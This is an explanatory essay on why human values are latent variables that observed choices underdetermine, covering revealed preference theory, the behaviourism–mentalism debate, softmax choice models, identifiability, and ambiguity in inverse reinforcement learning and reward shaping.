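# Values as latent variables: why human preferences cannot be read directly off observed choices

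## What does it mean to call a value a latent variable?

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is inferred from other things rather than observed. Human values fit this description. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers try to infer what people care about from what people do, but the same act usually fits more than one answer. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can holds tuna. One could add that he is shopping for a neighbour, or that he dislikes all fish and is buying the can for his cat.

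Social scientists have long worked with latent variables. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly, so they observe answers to test questions and include intelligence in their model to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the next. Researchers likewise infer quality of life from observable variables such as income, health and schooling. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats a social media post's value to its reader as a latent variable, and uses one especially trustworthy signal to anchor the others.

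In *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, Bollen (2002) reviews several definitions of the term and proposes a minimal one, under which a variable is latent in a sample if the sample holds no values of it for at least some cases. Temperature was latent in this sense until someone built an accurate thermometer. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on what has been measured, and can change. Whether the thing behind the variable is real is a separate, disputed question. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent variable models only make consistent sense if it is. Bollen leaves the question open but insists that the variable in the model and the property in the person are different things, even when they share a name.

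### From values to a choice

Ben's choice of a can depends on his values, but also on what he believes the can contains, which options the shop offers, and how well he works out which option serves what he wants. An observer sees only the choice that results.

An observer who leaves out any part of the chain will mistake its effects for the effects of values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare, or transport the person cannot use. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, point out that nobody observes beliefs directly either. They describe a computer user who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A program that recorded the keystrokes and treated every action as intended might infer that this person likes resetting passwords.

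The *choice model* is the assumed rule that connects the two ends of the chain. It specifies the probability of each choice, given a person's values, beliefs and options. Every inference from choices to values uses a choice model, even if nobody states it. For example, "people buy what they want" is a choice model, though Ben may be a counterexample to it.

In machine learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the world or each action to represent how much a person values it. A *policy* specifies what the person would do in every situation in a given environment. Given a reward function and a set of beliefs, one can calculate a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to infer the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that econometricians and computer scientists independently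 developed very similar mathematics for this inference.

Inferring people's preferences from their choices can help predict what they will do in conditions that past records don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish cars. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied so little that past records are nearly useless for predicting what a tax cut would do. Economists led by Gillingham therefore estimated what car owners care about from their choices under the existing tax, and computed what the same people would choose under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. That calculation needed a correct estimate of preferences, because a summary of past behaviour could not have supported it.

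Researchers in this field use their terms loosely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, complain that "reward" is used for what is desirable in itself, for what is merely useful and for a biological learning signal. Here, a *value* is something a person cares about, and a *preference* is a ranking of one option over another that results from the person's values and beliefs together. *Utility* is a number representing how good an option is for the person, and *reward* is the number that a model assigns to a single state or action and adds up over time.

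The distinctions matter for a case like Miriam's, also from de Font-Reaulx. She gets a flu shot because she does not want the flu. A utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, and being healthy above being ill, but it cannot represent that she wants the first because she wants the second. An observer who attached the reward to the vaccination itself would predict her choice correctly but misdescribe her reason for it.

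### Softmax choice

People do not pick the same thing every time, so a usable choice model has to leave room for variation. The most common one is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality. It makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better options are more likely but not certain. For two options, A and B, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

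where uA and uB are the utilities of the options and b measures how closely the person's choices follow them. With b at zero the person picks at random. As b grows, the person takes the better option more and more reliably.

Suppose a diner orders soup (A) over salad (B) 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The formula sets the odds equal to exp(b(uA − uB)), and exp(1) is about 2.7, so b(uA − uB) is about 1. It would be about 2 if the diner chose soup 88% of the time, and zero at 50%. The choices determine only the product of b and uA − uB, because a strong preference followed inconsistently can produce the same percentages as a mild preference followed more consistently.

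The literature explains the other 27% of meals in two different ways. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, each dish has some extra appeal that changes from day to day and is known to the diner but not the observer. The diner always orders the best dish at that moment. If the extra appeal follows a bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution, the diner's choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula by assuming that the diner makes mistakes. This diner falls short of the best possible reward by some average amount, and softmax is the distribution that adds no further assumption about how. The larger the shortfall, the smaller b is.

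The diner either wanted the salads on those days or chose them by mistake. Anyone choosing lunch for this diner would want to know which explanation is true, but fitting the formula cannot distinguish the two because both give the same percentages.

Much AI training relies on this model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise that people have a latent reward function behind their stated preferences, "or that this is a reasonable modeling assumption". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think richer models are necessary. Random noise does not capture the systematic ways people depart from their own interests, such as when the wording of a choice sways them.

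### When more data do not help

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Statisticians usually call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions over the data (Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*). If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of that data will distinguish them.

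Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds between two explanations by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose Ben buys cans for a food bank and never learns what was in them. An observer starts out thinking it three times as likely that he wants anchovies as that he wants tuna and mistakes the anchovies for it. Both explanations give the same probability that he will pick a can of anchovies, so when he does, the observer multiplies the odds by 1. The same happens with every further can, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million cans.

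Having too little data is a different and milder problem. Suppose an observer thinks the diner is three times as likely to be indifferent (choosing soup half the time) as to lean towards soup (choosing it 73% of the time). After ten meals, seven of them soup, the odds are still about 1.35 to 1 in favour of indifference, which settles nothing. After a hundred meals, 73 of them soup, the odds are roughly 20,000 to 1 in favour of a lean towards soup. More observations can settle the question because the two explanations predict different frequencies.

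Watching Ben make more purchases would not help his observer, but background knowledge might. De Font-Reaulx notes that if the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. But then the answer comes from that knowledge, not from the purchases. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes this point about unidentifiable quantities in general. One can always assign them prior probabilities and compute a result, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about that part of the question. Readers may still mistake the result for something the data showed.

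The other possibility is to collect a different kind of data. Somebody could hand Ben two clearly labelled cans, or ask him what he thinks he is buying. Brain recordings could also help in principle. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) shows that they can distinguish between two models of a person that predict the same choices, if the models predict different neural measurements. The paper adds that neither choices nor recordings can identify what counts as making the person better off.

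Values can still be inferred from choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, concludes that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with sound estimates of uncertainty. This result depends on a model of how the choosers reason. More generally, a value is identifiable only relative to a kind of data and a choice model.

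### When the model is wrong

Ben's observer had too many explanations that fitted perfectly, but it is also possible to have none. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the way the data arise. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. However many points there are, the best line for the left-hand part of the curve differs from the best line for the right-hand part, and neither fits the whole curve well.

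He then considers people buying drinks. Shoppers want cold drinks on warm days, but the model's data don't include the temperature. If another recorded variable happens to correlate with heat, the fitted model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to that variable. Or it may estimate closer utilities for hot and cold drinks, so that shoppers seem to care less than they do about which they get. Either way, the model can predict the recorded sales quite well, but it may fail badly once conditions change.

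Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a latent variable represents what its label says. Steinhardt writes that calling a variable the utility function "does not make it so". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that try to serve people with differing values, also warns that in current methods, a component that predicts people's comparisons well need not correspond to any stable value. It recommends checking the component's interpretation with the people concerned.

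### Hidden from whom?

The values discussed so far are hidden from an observer. Ben may know that he wants tuna, but someone watching him can't see that directly. This is what Steinhardt means by a latent value function.

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a second way in which values involve something hidden, this time from the person who holds them as well. People mostly care about things they do not perceive directly. Ben wants actual tuna but can see only a closed tin. A parent wants a child to be happy and sees a smile. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living a good life somewhere, and may never find out. In each case the person has a *world-model*, an internal picture of what exists and how it works, and the thing they care about is a latent variable in that picture. They estimate it from what they see and hear, as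 a psychologist estimates intelligence from test scores.

The two claims are easy to confuse because both use the word "latent", but they are distinct. A perfect mind-reader would overcome the first difficulty by learning that Ben wants tuna, but neither of them would know what is in the tin. This second difficulty also limits what choices can show, because people act on their estimates. If a shop put tuna labels on its anchovies, Ben would buy the wrong fish, and his purchase would look the same as if the tin held tuna. And if nothing a person does could affect the missing friend, none of their choices will reveal their hope for that friend.

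## Are preferences anything more than patterns of choice?

Revealed preference theory is an approach in economics that works from people's choices and tries to avoid claims about their minds. Its boldest defenders hold that saying a shopper prefers pears to plums just means that the shopper takes pears when both are on offer. If they are right, there are no hidden preferences behind people's choices to infer.

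### Utility from choices alone

In the 1930s economists explained demand by supposing that each consumer ranks goods by utility, though nobody knew how to measure utility. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed replacing utility with a rule about behaviour, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks x while y is available never picks y while x is available. From this rule he derived most of what utility theory implied about how purchases respond to prices. Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 from the strong axiom, which also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x.

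The strong axiom forbids circular choices that the weak axiom allows. Suppose a shopper takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and an apple over a plum. These choices are consistent, and any numbers in the right order will represent them, such as 3 for the apple, 2 for the pear and 1 for the plum. Now suppose the shopper instead takes the plum over the apple. The shopper has not reversed any single pair, so the weak axiom still holds. But no numbers can represent these choices, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the plum's, and the plum's higher than the apple's. Houthakker proved that consumers who obey the strong axiom buy as if they were maximising some utility function.

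Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that one could observe what a consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat devised a test that needs only a finite list of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) restates his theorem that the list fits a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle with a strict step in it. A step is strict if the basket passed over would have cost less than the one bought. Say a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and someone spends £9 on one loaf and four cheeses when four loaves and one cheese would have cost £6. The next week the prices swap, and the same person spends £9 on four loaves and one cheese when last week's basket would have cost £6. Each basket was bought when the other was cheaper, so no utility function on which more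 is better fits both weeks. If a list passes the test, Afriat's method builds a utility function from it.

Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, but his successors showed how to construct a utility function from choices. Being able to construct the function doesn't settle whether it describes anything inside the person choosing, and people may mean very different things by "revealed preference theory". Some mean the research programme of testing choices for consistency, fitting a utility function and using it to predict new choices. Others mean the claim that economists should test their theories only against choices. The most contested version is the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice.

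An economist could use Afriat's methods, and even refuse to look at surveys or brain scans, while still thinking that choices are evidence of something in the mind. Dietrich and List (2012) observe in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the word "revealed" suggests this view. Only the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, which philosophers call *behaviourism* about preferences, conflicts with treating them as latent. The opposing view, *mentalism*, is that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices.

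### The case for stopping at choice

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is the best-known recent defence of behaviourism. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes their statement that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". Dietrich and List read Gul and Pesendorfer as also holding that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view, if a diner orders salad on 27% of days, there is no fact beyond those choices about whether the diner wanted the salad or chose it by mistake.

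Defining preferences as patterns of choice is appealing partly because it separates economics from psychology. If economists mean only a pattern of choice by "preference", a psychologist's discovery about pleasure or brain activity cannot refute them. A 2006 Econlib post that criticises the definition accepts this point, noting that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers either.

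Dietrich and List answer that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about the people who used the pots. Economists could likewise use only evidence about choices and still have theories about what people want.

Thoma's (2021) defence of behaviourism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* is harder to answer because she concedes more. She accepts that people have desires and beliefs that explain what they do, but she denies that the preferences in an economist's model are among these desires and beliefs.

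Thoma's example is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the kitchen on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. She strictly prefers coffee on one day and tea on the other, since on either day she would have put up with some inconvenience to get her drink. A model whose only options are "coffee" and "tea" cannot represent this. To make her preferences consistent, the flatmate has to include in each option everything that might change her choice, such as the amount of caffeine, whether she has a meeting, and whether the milk is running out. But a half-asleep person making coffee has probably never formed an attitude to options described in such detail. Thoma concludes that the preference in the model is a record of what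 she does or would choose, not a state of her mind.

Economists who accept that preferences are only patterns of choice do not have to explain what causes those choices. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and researchers have also fitted decision theory to the choices of rats and pigeons. A model that does not specify a mechanism can cover all these cases.

Mentalists can also use black boxes. Many of them are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, so they need not know how a brain produces a preference to ascribe one. A preference that merely records past choices can also fail to predict new ones. Suppose the flatmate had only watched on mornings without meetings. "Always coffee over tea" would have summarised those mornings perfectly, but failed on the first morning with a meeting. Thoma's definition avoids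 this by including hypothetical choices, so what the person being watched would have drunk before a meeting is already part of her preference. But an observer cannot see hypothetical choices and has to infer them from actual ones, so the preference is still hidden, even though it is defined in terms of choice.

Thoma's argument also allows that she has desires. She likes coffee and wants to stay calm, and by her own account an observer can infer both from the pattern of her choices. She disagrees with the mentalists about what the word "preference" stands for in a decision model, and she could be right about that even if desires lie behind her choices.

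### The argument from belief

Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. If preferences were just patterns of choice, an observer would have to conclude that Sam prefers eating wasabi to leaving it, and predict that she will do it again. Hausman argues that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs, so economists cannot define preferences by choices alone. This problem is easy to miss in consumer choice theory, which usually assumes that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. Hausman thinks that economists already treat preferences as subjective states, and that Gul and Pesendorfer have misdescribed what their colleagues do.

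*Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) traces the mistake to economists' reasonable desire for testable theories, which some of them took to mean that theories must not mention anything unobservable. But a theory that mentions beliefs and preferences can still be tested through its predictions.

Behaviourists can reply that economists should take the chooser's beliefs into account when they describe the options. Thoma (2020) accepts this view, which she calls a "limited mentalism", in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. Sam mistook wasabi for avocado cream, so the economist should describe her as choosing avocado cream over an empty spoon. A preference for avocado cream also predicts her later behaviour much better than a preference for wasabi would. On this account the preference is still a pattern of choice, and the economist has made no claim about Sam's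 motives.

Whether this keeps motives out altogether is debatable. Sam believes countless things about the spoonful, for example that it is green and that it came from the jar on the left. A useful description includes only the beliefs that would make a difference to her choice, and the obvious reason why some beliefs make a difference is that they concern things she cares about. Thoma can respond that the difference is itself a fact about choice, which one could establish by changing what Sam believes and watching what she does. That seems a fair answer as far as the definition goes. But the experiment requires somebody who already knows what Sam believes, and the usual observer of choices does not. The observer sees the paste and the spoon, and cannot see that the option Sam chose was avocado cream. Limited mentalism may therefore rescue the claim that preferences are patterns of choice,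 but only by giving up the hope of reading them directly off observed behaviour. (Whether enough choices could reveal beliefs and wants together is a mathematical question of its own.)

### Can a preference explain a choice?

People often cite preferences to explain choices. But if preferring falafel to kebab just means choosing it, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Nothing causes itself, so preferences as behaviourists define them cannot cause the choices that make them up.

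Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation doesn't have to cite a cause and can instead show that a choice belongs to a wider pattern. Thoma quotes an older version of this idea from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain of England, although the mapmaker used only the terrain to draw it. She adds that the mentalist's explanations are often no better. If a child says she swapped one trading card for another "because I preferred it", that doesn't help, even if it truthfully reports her state of mind. A more useful explanation would be that the card completed a set, was prettier, or would win the next game.

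This reply works for explanations that only need to fit a choice into a pattern, but it works less well when several motives fit the same pattern. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the guest takes the small one. Judged by size alone, these choices break Samuelson's weak axiom, because the guest takes the medium apple when the small one is available and then the small apple when the medium one is available. Describing the options more finely removes the inconsistency, as it did with coffee and tea. But the host still can't tell whether the guest is following a rule of politeness, hoping for approval, or acting on some more complicated taste in apples.

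Dietrich and List think that one of these explanations is correct, and that other evidence, such as the guest's own account, can help identify it. The correct explanation is useful because it applies to new situations. If the motive is politeness, the guest will probably take the large apple when eating alone. A mentalist has a reason to expect that choice in advance, while a behaviourist can add it to the pattern after someone observes it.

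They also offer a general argument for mentalism. Scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, including things nobody can directly observe, such as electrons. Another of their examples was the Higgs boson, which physicists' theory required but which was not announced as discovered until July 2012, three months after the paper came out. The best theories of human decision-making refer to beliefs and desires. Economics is a science like any other, so economists should accept that beliefs and desires are real unless they have special reasons to doubt those theories.

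The weak point in the argument is the claim that economic theories refer to desires. Behaviourists agree that the theories contain utility functions but deny that these functions stand for anything in the head, and a theory can use a function without settling what it stands for. The argument will mostly persuade people who already interpret economics as being about mental states.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who has clear desires but, through some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that satisfies them least. This person's choices pass every consistency test, but the ranking they maximise is the exact reverse of what the person wants. In a less extreme example, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A because that file is on top, ignoring the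 contents. An observer wrongly concludes that the employer thinks A is better.

Some preferences never lead to a choice. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players most want to match on a, next prefer to match on b, and like a mismatch least. If both pick b, each would rather that both had picked a, but neither can bring that about alone, so neither player's choices in the game reveal this preference. Economists still rely on it when they call the outcome bad for both players. A behaviourist could say that each player would choose the match on a if given control of both moves, but we would have to infer that hypothetical choice.

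### Cake or death

All these cases involve an error, an odd motive or a choice that nobody gets to make. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices would be insufficient even if people were perfectly rational and chose correctly every time. Their example is a person who always takes cake when the alternative is a painful death. It seems safe to conclude that she is better off with cake. But suppose that her utility depends on the menu, meaning the set of outcomes available to her, as well as on the outcome she gets. The following numbers are one illustration:

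| Outcome | Utility if it is the only one available | Utility if she picks it with both available |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 5 | 8 |
| Death | 10 | 0 |

Given the choice between cake and death, she always takes cake, because choosing cake is worth 8 to her and choosing death is worth 0. If somebody else decides for her, cake is worth 5 and death is worth 10, so the best policy is to impose death. Her behaviour reveals only the order of the numbers in the right-hand column, which apply when she chooses. It places no restriction on the numbers in the left-hand column, which apply when somebody else does.

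Asking her to choose between two menus, one with only cake and one with only death, does not test the left-hand column. Both outcomes are still available to her while she chooses, so the right-hand column applies and she picks cake again. Any experiment that gives her a choice changes the situation it was meant to test.

Economists who infer welfare from choice assume that having to choose does not change how a person ranks the outcomes. Without that assumption, people's choices to avoid a painful death would not rule out that they would be happiest if someone imposed one on them, since the mere presence of an alternative might turn the best outcome into the worst. Nobody believes this, because everything people know about death and pain counts against it, but that knowledge does not come from the choices. Köszegi and Rabin think such assumptions are often very reasonable. They argue that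 even the classical theory needs them, so an economist cannot reject a theory of people's mistakes merely because it too rests on assumptions that choices cannot test.

The assumption is also sometimes false. Köszegi and Rabin cite psychological research and a 2001 model by Gul and Pesendorfer themselves, in which having to choose can affect how someone ranks the options. For example, Sen's dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered the bowl, but might be happiest if the host handed over the large one.

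A behaviourist can refuse to discuss what would make the guest happiest. Some economists think welfare economics should study only which arrangements people would agree to, and a preference that never affects anyone's choices cannot change what they would agree to. Köszegi and Rabin consider this view extreme. They think policymakers may want to respect what people value even when people do not choose accordingly. The host who wants the guest to enjoy the meal is in the same position, and cannot find out what the guest would enjoy by offering the bowl again.

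## If people chose perfectly, what would their choices show?

Suppose that people have values behind their choices and always know what they are choosing, and that an observer has the correct choice model and unlimited time to watch. No real observer has such good conditions, so anything that stays hidden in this case will also stay hidden from real observers who have only choices to go on.

### Recovering a ranking

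*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes an experimenter who repeatedly offers a person two options and records which one the person takes. The options might be baskets with any amounts of bread and cheese, so there are infinitely many. Each choice shows only that the person likes the chosen basket at least as much as the other, since a person who is indifferent still has to pick one. Even so, the experimenter can recover the person's whole ranking to any accuracy she likes, given enough choices and a few conditions.

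The experimenter must use baskets that come arbitrarily close to every possible basket, and she must eventually ask about every pair of the baskets she uses. The person must not be indifferent across whole regions of baskets. If one basket is at least as good as another, some tiny change to the two must make the first strictly better, which holds for anyone who always wants a little more bread. Finally, the experimenter must decide in advance which rankings she will consider, and no sequence of permitted rankings may converge to one she has excluded.

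The result fails without the last condition. Suppose a person prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, and the experimenter asks about numbers between 0 and 1 but never about 0 itself. However many answers she collects, they also fit someone who ranks 0 level with 1, likes numbers less and less from 0 up to some tiny number, and prefers larger numbers from there on. More questions move that tiny number closer to 0 but never eliminate it. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the person prefers, some rankings fit every answer collected so far yet get closer to total indifference as the answers accumulate. The experimenter can exclude these rankings by assuming, for example, that more bread is always better, but that assumption does not come from the answers.

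A version of the theorem covers people who make mistakes, as long as they are more likely than not to take the preferred option in each pair. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often they err, and she can choose the permitted ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Optimists about inferring values can fairly count this as a success, because it requires so little knowledge of how people make mistakes.

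A ranking contains less information than a set of numerical utilities. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the same work, found utility functions harder to recover than rankings. As the list of answers grows, any ranking that fits it approaches the person's own, but only carefully selected utility functions are sure to approach the person's utility function. Everyday choices are also seldom between two finished baskets. One step leads to another, and an observer has to work out which steps the person cared about.

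### Units, zero points and empty explanations

In inverse reinforcement learning, the *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well under a given choice model. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines it for several kinds of data. For a perfect chooser, it contains every reward function under which no other policy would earn more than the observed one. For a softmax chooser, it contains every reward function that predicts the observed choice frequencies exactly. An observer with several kinds of data can narrow the set to the reward functions that fit all of them.

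The feasible set has many members partly because choices do not fix the units of reward. The diner's orders of soup and salad fix only the product of b and the utility gap, so a gap of 10 with a b of 0.1 fits them as well as a gap of 1 with a b of 1. This is a small case of the general difficulty of separating wants from mistakes. Choices do not fix a zero point either, since adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. That seems right for one diner, but the scale matters when two diners with opposite tastes have to share a dish. If each orders their favourite 73% of the time, somebody who wants to please the one who cares more cannot tell from their orders which one that is.

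Mistakes can help an observer who does know b. Suppose b is 1, and a diner takes soup over salad 73% of the time and soup over plain bread 95% of the time. The gaps in value are about 1 and 3. A perfect chooser would take the soup every time in both cases, so the observer would learn that soup is best but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind contain strictly more information than perfect ones. They add that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on having enough data to measure every frequency exactly.

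Another problem is that a constant reward fits any behaviour. If every action in every state has the same reward, anything a person does counts as optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the abundance of fitting reward functions "degeneracy". They suggested choosing the one that makes the observed policy stand out most from its alternatives, which is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour itself doesn't support that choice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine records from several imperfect demonstrators of the same task, assuming a limit on how far each falls short of the best performance. Each new record can shrink the set of reward functions that fit, but it cannot rule out the constant reward.

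Softmax choice rules out the constant reward, because someone who valued soup and salad equally would order each half the time. But it allows another reward that explains just as little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that one can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the diner, that gives about −0.31 for soup and −1.31 for salad, and this gap of 1 fits the diner's choices perfectly when b is 1. The method works in any single environment where the person sometimes takes every available action, even if they act purely from habit. A perfect fit to behaviour in one environment is therefore no evidence that the person is a softmax chooser.

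### Rewards that move along the path

A commuter can leave her office through a garden or along a street. The garden leads to the east platform and the street to the west platform, and trains home leave from both. She values the garden at 1 and everything else on the way at 0. An observer who sees her walk through the garden every day wonders whether she might instead value the street at 2 and the west platform at −2.

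| | True reward | Observer's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 1 |
| Street | 0 | 2 |
| East platform | 0 | 0 |
| West platform | 0 | −2 |
| **Total: garden, then east** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total: street, then west** | 0 | 0 |
| **Total after a swap: garden, then west** | 1 | −1 |
| **Total after a swap: street, then east** | 0 | 2 |

Each route has the same total reward under both functions, so both predict that she will take the garden. They also give the same probabilities under softmax choice. Now suppose builders reroute the paths so that the garden leads to the west platform and the street to the east. The garden still has the higher total under the true reward function, but the street has the higher total under the alternative.

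The alternative is an example of *reward shaping*. To shape a reward function, one gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. In the commuter's case there is no discounting, so γ is 1, and the potential is 2 at the west platform and 0 everywhere else. She gains an extra 2 on arriving there and loses it again on leaving, so the route's total does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. Apart from a change of scale, it is also the only alteration with this guarantee unless one knows more about the environment.

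Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a shaped reward can fail when actions start to lead somewhere else. They propose allowing only reward functions that depend on the current state and not on the action taken there. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets certain conditions. The proof does not cover the commuter if the only states are the platforms she can reach. An observer who let her reward depend only on the platform would explain her behaviour by giving the east platform a value of 1, and would send her down the street after the paths were rerouted. The observer could avoid this mistake by treating the garden as a separate state, but would already have to suspect that the garden matters.

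### Values that choices never touch

Even perfect choices cannot show how much a person values something that none of their actions affect. Skalse and colleagues show that when an observer sees only the paths people follow, the rewards for anything those people could never reach can take any value. For example, many people care about the happiness of strangers whom they will never meet or affect. The feasible set for such a person includes a reward function on which the strangers' happiness matters enormously, one on which it does not matter, and one on which the person would like the strangers to suffer, and all three predict the same choices.

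If a perfect chooser could go into a casino every evening but always walks past it, an observer can conclude that going in is not worth more to them than walking home. The observer cannot tell whether they find casinos mildly dull or unbearable.

A system that acts for the person may have abilities the person lacks. If it could affect the strangers, it would need the part of the reward function that the person's choices did not reveal. Setting that part to zero assumes the person is indifferent to what happens to the strangers, even if nobody intended that assumption.

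### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds, according to whether further experiments could remove it. *Representational* ambiguity covers the choice of units and zero point, and the constant reward. No experiment can remove it, but they consider it superficial because reward functions that differ only in units and zero point lead to the same behaviour in every environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two reward functions recommend the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another.

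They illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then it values y, and the experimenter learns something about how much. Rerouting the commuter's paths would work the same way. If she kept walking through the garden, the observer could rule out the theory that she loves the street and hates the west platform.

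If experimenters could rearrange the environment at will, they would need few experiments to learn an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh attach rewards only to states and begin with a knockout contest, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, to find the best and worst. The agent then chooses between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble between those two. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state, the state's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter can find these odds for all the states at once by repeatedly halving the possible range. With a hundred states, about twenty experiments would give every reward to within 1%.

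This assumes that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state and can send it anywhere, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic for the environments people live in. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) later studied a less demanding arrangement, in which a system acts for a person in one task after another, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the system's choice surprises them.

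### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless to any task in which every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same result. They worked out what ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Here b is known and the environment stays the same.

| What the observer sees | What stays open |
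|---|---|
| All the actions that are best for a perfect chooser, in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a softmax chooser takes each action, in every state | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| The paths that a softmax chooser follows | The same, plus the reward for anything out of reach |
| A perfect chooser's ranking of gambles over whole paths | Scale, some kinds of shaping, and the reward for anything out of reach |

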